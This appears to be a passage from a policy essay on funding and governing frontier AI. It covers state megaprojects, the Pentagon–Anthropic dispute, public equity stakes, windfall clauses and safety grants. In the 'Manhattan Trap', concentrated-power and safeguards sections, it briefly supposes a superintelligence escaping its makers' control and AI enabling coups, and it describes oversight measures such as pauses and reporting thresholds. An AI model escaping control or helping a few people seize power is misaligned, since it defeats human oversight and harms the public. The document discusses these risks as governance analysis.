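A rich country could afford much more. Matching OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026 would cost the United States more than five times the yearly budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities. But that is only about 5% of the defence budget, so the Pentagon would be the easiest source of money for an American project. For Switzerland, the same sum would be about 5% of GDP.

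### Staff and speed

A state may find it harder to hire staff than to raise money. Most American federal employees can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while Anthropic's employees own an average of about $44 million in shares, equal to 220 years of that salary. Some researchers will accept less for work they believe in. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though testing models takes far fewer people than building them.

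A government can avoid its own pay scale by hiring contractors, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo did. Contractors already run nearly all of the Department of Energy's laboratories. But if the contractors are ordinary companies, their shareholders will expect a return.

Governments also buy things slowly. The European Commission announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025 and took 17 months to open the bidding. In 2024, xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Procurement rules make it harder for officials to waste money or give contracts to their friends, but by the time a state had bought the chips for one generation of models, companies might be training the next.

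### How likely is an American state project?

In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely the government was to lead the development of the first AI that makes leading teams ten times faster at research on algorithms and model designs. Respondents answered on the assumption that someone in the United States would build such a system by the end of 2035.

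A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided whether and when to start or stop developing the model and acquired the finished model. Strict regulation would not count, nor would buying a model a company had already built.

The participants met online for three hours. Each made a private forecast, then saw everyone else's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms. The organisers showed them historical data, led a discussion and let them revise their forecasts, without requiring them to agree.

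The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* gives the share that the government led in each:

- megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP: 78%
- ambitious science and engineering projects: 63%
- technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses: 57%
- general-purpose technologies, such as the computer: 40%
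- important past AI systems: 23%

A simple statistical model that treated all five groups as equally relevant gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval from 21 to 88%. The participants' average estimate was much lower, at 34%, with policy experts averaging 40% and professional forecasters 28%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain a perfectly informed forecaster's answer, and these ranges averaged 11 to 61%.

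The 34% is a forecast of who will be in control, not of who will pay. The table splits it into the five forms the participants considered. The last column is an inference from the definitions.

| Form of project | Probability | Would the state have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led group of laboratories | 14% | Not necessarily |
| One company under a voluntary contract | 9% | Yes |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Yes |
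| Company nationalised partway through | 4% | Yes |
| Company compelled by law | 3% | Probably |

One participant pointed out that a group of laboratories might need only coordination, with the companies still funding their own work. The chance that the state pays for most of the work could therefore be closer to 20%.

The historical data probably make state projects look more successful than they are, because they include only technologies that somebody managed to develop and so leave out failed projects such as the Superconducting Super Collider. But they also leave out the Human Genome Project because it was international, although the US government paid for most of it.

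The discussion also didn't bring the participants much closer together. Their first forecasts predicted their final ones very well, which suggests that they disagreed about things three hours of argument couldn't settle. Four of them thought the technology might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had a project ready. That argument looks stronger now that Anthropic has told investors its next models may soon speed up AI research dramatically.

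### The case for a single state project

In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China does. Other supporters of a single project hope it would be safer.

They argue that a merger would end the race between American companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a team with no rivals takes every precaution, because skipping any can't improve its chance of winning. But a national project would still have foreign rivals, and by the same formula two hostile governments would be only slightly safer than five less hostile companies.

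A state could also protect its models better. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports RAND's finding that, without their own government's help, companies might be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing the weights. Anthropic has also said that it might be unable to reach that level of security alone. This is a strong argument for government help with security, but a state could offer the same guards, vetting and intelligence to private laboratories. Secret state projects are also vulnerable to theft, as when spies inside the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb.

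A state project would not have to earn a return. It could leave a finished model unused for a year without going bankrupt, and a government acting for its citizens would consider harms to them that a company's shareholders could ignore. NASA's experience with the Shuttle suggests that deadlines and budgets might still produce some of the same pressure.

Finally, supporters argue that voters should have a say over a technology that could change all their lives. They can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders. This argument is much weaker if the project is as secret as the Manhattan Project.

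### Concentrated power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the effects on racing and security unclear. A single Western project would end the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China into racing harder. It might protect its secrets better, but it would be a more attractive target. They tentatively concluded that centralising would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

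Competing companies limit one another. If one charges too much or builds a model with hidden loyalties to its owner, customers can go elsewhere and rivals have a reason to expose it. A single project would have no domestic rivals, and it could keep its best models for itself.

The danger is greater if AI can replace the people leaders now depend on. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers and officials to obey, and many of them may refuse. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and two colleagues argued that AI workers and weapons could remove this obstacle. A private monopoly would pose a similar threat, but a government already has an army and the power to arrest its critics.

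Supporters can fairly reply that courts and legislatures already check governments, and that power held by a handful of companies is not widely distributed. But the checks on governments work slowly and depend on judges and legislators knowing what the project is doing.

Many countries would also expect a state project to serve military aims. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control an American project, if one existed. National security was the main reason they expected the government to start one, and the defence budget would be the easiest place to find the money. Military control would probably exclude many of the foreign researchers who work at American laboratories. It would also increase secrecy, making it harder for outside scientists to test the project's safety claims.

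### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give the state that had it a decisive military advantage. But if so, a rival that thought it was losing might attack before the leader finished. A system powerful enough to defeat another country could also escape its makers' control, or let a few people overthrow democracy at home.

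Katzke and Futerman therefore think that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. An invented example shows the difference from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side always does better by racing. Suppose that a government values the possible outcomes as follows:

- both sides hold back: 3
- it races alone: 2
- both race: 1
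- it holds back while the other side races: 0

If the government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than 50%, so inspections that made each side confident in the other could end the race. But if racing while the other held back were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be worth 1 + 3p on average, which is always more than 3p, so the government would race even if it fully trusted its rival.

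The disagreement is therefore mostly about how bad it would be to win. Someone who expects to control a superintelligence will value winning alone far more than someone who expects to lose control of it. Governments may also disagree about this, and one that thinks it can win safely is enough to start a race. A national project would make matters worse by leading every rival to conclude that p had fallen.

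### A CERN for AI

An international project could avoid a race between its members. Supporters of the idea, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, often cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 25 countries jointly own and pay for. Each country has one vote and contributes according to its national income.

People use the name "CERN for AI" for quite different proposals. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan for a European laboratory that would develop trustworthy AI, at an estimated cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The yearly cost would be seven or eight times CERN's annual budget of roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs, but about a quarter of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Such a laboratory could do excellent safety research, but it would add another developer to the race unless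 it stayed behind the frontier.

A stricter version would allow only one project in the world. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium to develop the most advanced AI, while its members banned such work everywhere else. This would end the race if every country with enough chips joined and obeyed the ban. It would also concentrate more power in one institution than any national project would, although many governments would share that power.

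CERN's rules would be hard to copy. Its founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. If an AI laboratory published the weights of a dangerous model, it would give the model to everyone. If it kept them secret, it would have to decide which member states to trust with them. CERN is also slow. Its member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and it first ran in 2008, a delay physicists could accept because no company was competing with them to find the Higgs boson.

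William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a better model. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, and each country's votes depended on how much it invested. The United States began with about 61%. A powerful country is more likely to join on such terms, but the others would have to accept that it could outvote them.

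### How could a state project be made safer?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards in case the United States centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. The safeguards are based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased the compute behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for stopping work, so that leaders had time to react. Staff who thought the project was unsafe could object through a formal dissent channel, where someone else would present their case to keep them anonymous.

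The model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system might have helped in 1986, when the officials who approved the space shuttle Challenger's last flight didn't know that engineers were still objecting.

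Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could stop the project from training a new model or giving an existing one more freedom to act. Anthropic's trustees have no such power over individual models.

Other safeguards are meant to make it possible to give up the race. The project would study how hard it is to control AI more capable than people, and its leaders would be ready to stop if the evidence was bad. One team would develop ways to check that other countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI, such as controls built into chips. In the trust dilemma, this team would aim to raise p.

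These are sensible proposals, and a private laboratory could adopt most of them. In a state project, whether they worked would depend heavily on the board's independence. A president who could replace its members at will could get the decisions he wanted, and a government that had started the project to beat China would be tempted to use that power.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop two safety restrictions on its model Claude, which prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement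 worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers hadn't foreseen the surveillance that AI would make possible.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

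Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. He made the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had not first given the company a chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

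But in the latest ruling, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a broader law from 2018, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read this law as covering any supplier that might alter a product so that it refuses to work, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

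The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, also objects that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their legal position.

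The two decisions can both stand because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

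### Is public money free of pressure?

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument. An elected government is supposed to decide how its armed forces fight, within the law, and it can't plan an operation around software that might refuse instructions. Hart and colleagues raised a similar worry about private owners of weapons, who could hold out in an emergency. But the Pentagon could have met this concern by buying from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such objections.

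Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it far more, hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Even so, its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. A laboratory that got all its money from the government would have had to give in or close.

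This was a dispute with a customer, and a government that funds research through grants may behave differently. Ai2 receives money from the National Science Foundation and still publishes nearly everything it does. But in 2025 the foundation cancelled more than 1,000 grants, many of them for research on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer fitted the new administration's priorities. A safety researcher with a public grant doesn't have to please investors but could lose it after an election.

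The dispute was also about how the military could use a finished model, so it provides little evidence about how carefully a state would develop one. It does show that a government can oppose a safety restriction even with no profit at stake, and that it can make threats no investor can. If the Pentagon had owned the laboratory, there would have been no contract to refuse. The researchers could have objected or resigned, but the Pentagon would still have had the model.

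## Can public and private money be combined?

A government can influence private laboratories without fully owning one. It can take a stake in a company, attach conditions to its help, or pay for research that companies neglect. Companies can also promise the public part of their profits. Under all the proposals in this table, investors and customers would still pay for most frontier AI.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who decides | Who gains | Return requirement |
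|---|---|---|---|---|
| State takes half the shares | Investors, customers | Public commission and private owners | Citizens and private owners | Limited |
| State takes about 5% | Investors, customers | Private owners | Mostly private owners | Proceeds shared |
| Open global investment | Investors worldwide, including states | Shareholders, within state rules | Shareholders, and states through tax | Proceeds shared |
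| Windfall clause | Investors, customers | The company | Shareholders, and the public if profits are enormous | Proceeds shared |
| Conditions on permits and purchases | Investors, customers | The company, within the conditions | Shareholders | Limited |
| Grants for safety research | Taxpayers | Funding agency and researchers | Anyone who can use the results | Removed for that research |

### Small public stakes

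In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning is that as machines do more of the work, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory".

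President Trump told reporters on 5 June that "pieces could be given to the American public", partly so that people would like AI better. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that stakes of 1 to 5% were under discussion. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company and wanted other laboratories to do the same. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 per American. If the government paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, each American would get about $9 a year.

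Little seems to have come of this so far. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. An unnamed source denied that Anthropic and the administration had discussed a stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Tom's Hardware reported that Google and Meta had not said they would take part. Trump had released no detailed plan by July, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised in PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI's Potential Wealth Boom*.

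The US government already owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing firms, often received in exchange for federal money, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The value of its 9.9% stake in Intel had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, though most chip shares were rising too.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, with the tax paid in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would give another 100 million to the government, which would then own half the company. The company would receive nothing in return, so the fund wouldn't pay for any research.

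A seven-member commission would manage and vote the shares. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Members couldn't own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years. The commission would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare, competition, the environment and financial solvency, and the directors it appointed could pursue these aims even if that cost shareholders money. This would give them more freedom than the directors of a public benefit corporation, who have to balance public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The new shares would also have to match the existing classes, so at Anthropic the fund would presumably get counterparts of the founders' and trustees' special shares.

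In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that a 5% yearly payout would give every American more than $1,000. That is about $350 billion a year. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half of the shares and receive an equal amount. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could spend about that much on capital projects in 2026. The fund could sell shares instead, as the LPE Project suggests, but selling large amounts every year might lower their price.

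The bill would make it much harder to raise money by selling shares, because the company would have to give the fund a free share for every one it sold. Suppose a company half owned by the fund is worth $990 billion and raises another $10 billion. It is now worth $1,000 billion, so the new investors need 1% of it, the fund keeps 50%, and the earlier private investors are left with 49%. The value of their shares falls from $495 billion to $490 billion. They would gain only if the company turned the $10 billion into something worth more than $20 billion. The bill would therefore double the return that existing investors need from research funded this way. Companies would probably borrow more or rely more on sales revenue.

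Sanders's proposal would also require companies with other businesses to separate them from AI within 90 days, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Google's advertising revenue could then no longer fund Google DeepMind, which would need its own customers or investors.

Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The risk of work moving abroad depends on how easily companies could move their data centres and staff, which are harder to move than a headquarters. Companies might also challenge the tax as unconstitutional.

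Roll Call (2026) described the bill in June as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends. A new version would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Would a part-owner regulate less?

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," Leddy quotes him as saying. OpenAI's offer became public while the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation.

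A small stake in an AI company would add little to the financial interest the government already has through tax. Federal tax takes 21% of a company's taxable profit. A 5% stake would add a claim on 5% of the remaining 79%, for a total of about 25%. A 50% stake would bring the total to about 60%. But a share price is much more visible than future tax revenue. If an official delayed a model, everyone could see how much the public fund had lost that day, but not the accident the delay had prevented.

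There is some evidence that governments are more lenient with organisations they own. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones, and were less likely to be penalised for it. These facilities belonged entirely to public bodies, so the effect of a 5% stake would probably be weaker. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest without owning any shares, because it wanted nuclear power to succeed.

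Supporters of public ownership think it brings benefits that a regulator can't. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) say that critics overlook its "civic dividends". Under the Sanders bill, the commission could use its votes and directors to oppose a dangerous release from inside the company, without waiting for a new law. But it would also manage the fund that voters expected to pay them $1,000 a year.

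A government could avoid much of this conflict with a "golden share", which carries special powers but needn't carry a claim on profits. The United States got one when it approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. A golden share in a laboratory could let the state block the release of a model without profiting from the releases it allowed. A government could still abuse this power for political ends, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may want fewer safety restrictions.

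Public owners also have to accept losses. Fortune (2026) asks what would happen if the chosen companies proved uncompetitive. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but households that had come to rely on the payments would still receive less. Alaska's oil fund, for example, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 a year later.

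### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI while people, funds and governments all over the world buy their shares. The companies' home government would set safety rules and could stop a model's development or sale. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them.

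In one version, a single American company does all the work. Any one foreign country and its citizens might together own up to 20% of it, and shares with extra votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that have agreed to rules on responsible AI. To make the American government's promises believable, the company could put data centres abroad. It could also give several countries digital keys that its data centres need to keep running, so that two thirds of those countries together could shut them down if the American government seized the company.

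Bostrom compares this with three public alternatives:

- **A Manhattan Project** would need huge sums of public money and would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. It would also put all the power in one government, whereas under open investment both the company and the state could refuse to go ahead.
- **A CERN** would include more countries, but it would be slow to set up, and staff from all over the world would make it hard to keep secrets.
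- **An Intelsat** is closest to Bostrom's model, because its members expected a financial return. But only states could join as owners. Bostrom wants rich and powerful individuals to own shares too, so that they have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

None of these would prevent rival projects. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building its own network, Intersputnik. Bostrom concedes that other countries might prefer an Intelsat-style organization, since it would look more legitimate and could spare them American tax on their profits.

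Bostrom compares fairness using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. If 4.2% of the world's people shared an American state project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership. The gap is small, and a laboratory's shares are less evenly spread than the stock market as a whole. Anthropic's seven founders alone own about 9% of the company's shares.

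The best argument for open investment is that it could ease the race between countries, since a country that owns part of a rival's company loses less if the rival wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would count as lower enmity, which makes disaster less likely. But shares can compensate a country only for lost money and don't reduce its fear of military defeat. Bostrom accepts that shares wouldn't make America's rivals give up their own projects today.

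Some critics object that Bostrom's plan would protect an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who, they think, made the world more dangerous. Ordinary taxes could recover part of it, though the promise against confiscation would limit how much. I think a bigger problem is that the influential people Bostrom wants to own shares, so that they will oppose nationalisation, would have the same reason to oppose a long pause. His plan relies on a government strong enough to stop a dangerous model but unable to take over the company that built it.

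Anthropic's listing moved the world closer to this model on profits, since people in many countries can now buy its shares. But it moved the world further from the model on control, because the founders hold 50.1% of general votes.

### The windfall clause

A company could also promise to give away part of any extraordinary profit. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed this "windfall clause" in 2020. The amount owed depends on the company's profit as a share of world economic output, so a company owes little or nothing unless AI brings it larger profits than almost any company has ever made.

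Suppose, for illustration only, that world output is $120 trillion a year and a company makes a profit of $3 trillion.

| Part of the profit | Share given away | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion (0.1% of world output) | 0% | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion (1%) | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |

The company would pay $370.8 billion, about 12% of its profit. A company with a profit of $150 billion would pay only $300 million. Anthropic would owe nothing at its current size, since even its adjusted operating profit is running at about $10 billion a year.

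Companies can afford to sign because they are so unlikely to have to pay, but for the same reason the clause barely changes their behaviour now. Investors would still keep 88% of a $3 trillion profit, so they would want to reach it almost as much as they would without the clause. The clause would share the benefits of AI if it goes well, but it does little to make a good outcome more likely.

Such a clause would also be hard to enforce against a company that earned 2.5% of the world's income. OpenAI's profit cap was a similar promise about large future profits, and the company replaced it after six years, before it had cost investors anything. A clause would be safer if outsiders had the right to sue over it and the company couldn't change it without their consent.

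### Conditions on permits and purchases

Governments can influence companies without owning shares in them. Bostrom points out that the American government usually owns no part of its weapons makers but controls them closely. It is their main customer, decides who gets security clearance, and puts its own inspectors in their factories.

Purchasing gives the government much less power over AI companies, which have many other customers. Anthropic, for example, refused the Pentagon's terms. Public buyers could still help set a standard that banks and hospitals copy, for instance by requiring an independent test of each model.

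Permits are more powerful because a company can't train a model without somewhere to put its chips. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, with conditions on security and on evaluating the national-security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order six months later. A condition that added $100 million to the cost of a $38 billion data centre would raise it by less than 0.3%, so few developers would abandon a good site over it. But they might if the condition could delay a model by months, especially if another state or country offered a site without that condition.

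These conditions restrict what a company may do to earn a return, but investors still demand one. The conditions have the same weakness as the contracts in Hart and colleagues' model, since an official can more easily check that a company ran a test than that its AI model is safe. They also work better if they cover every developer, because if only companies that want public help have to be careful, the others gain a competitive advantage.

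### Paying for neglected research

When a state pays for a piece of research, that research doesn't need to earn a return. State funding makes most sense for safety work that companies can't profit from.

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that combines public and private money, in July 2025. It began with £15 million (about $20 million) from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and offered researchers grants of up to £1 million. Companies can contribute to such a fund without controlling the results, provided that they don't choose the projects.

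The sums are still tiny. £15 million would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about ten hours. That much money can pay for a good deal of theory and many experiments on small models, but not for research that needs a frontier-sized training run. More public money might lead companies to cut their own safety budgets, in which case taxpayers would be subsidising shareholders. A government could reduce that risk by funding work that companies have shown little interest in, and by requiring grant holders to publish unless the results were dangerous.

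Governments could use data-centre permits to provide the compute that grants can't. If the permit for a one-gigawatt data centre required its owner to reserve 1% of capacity for outside safety researchers, the researchers would get the use of equipment and buildings worth about $380 million, 19 times the Alignment Project's starting budget. They would still need access to the laboratories' best models, which the government would have to make a separate condition.
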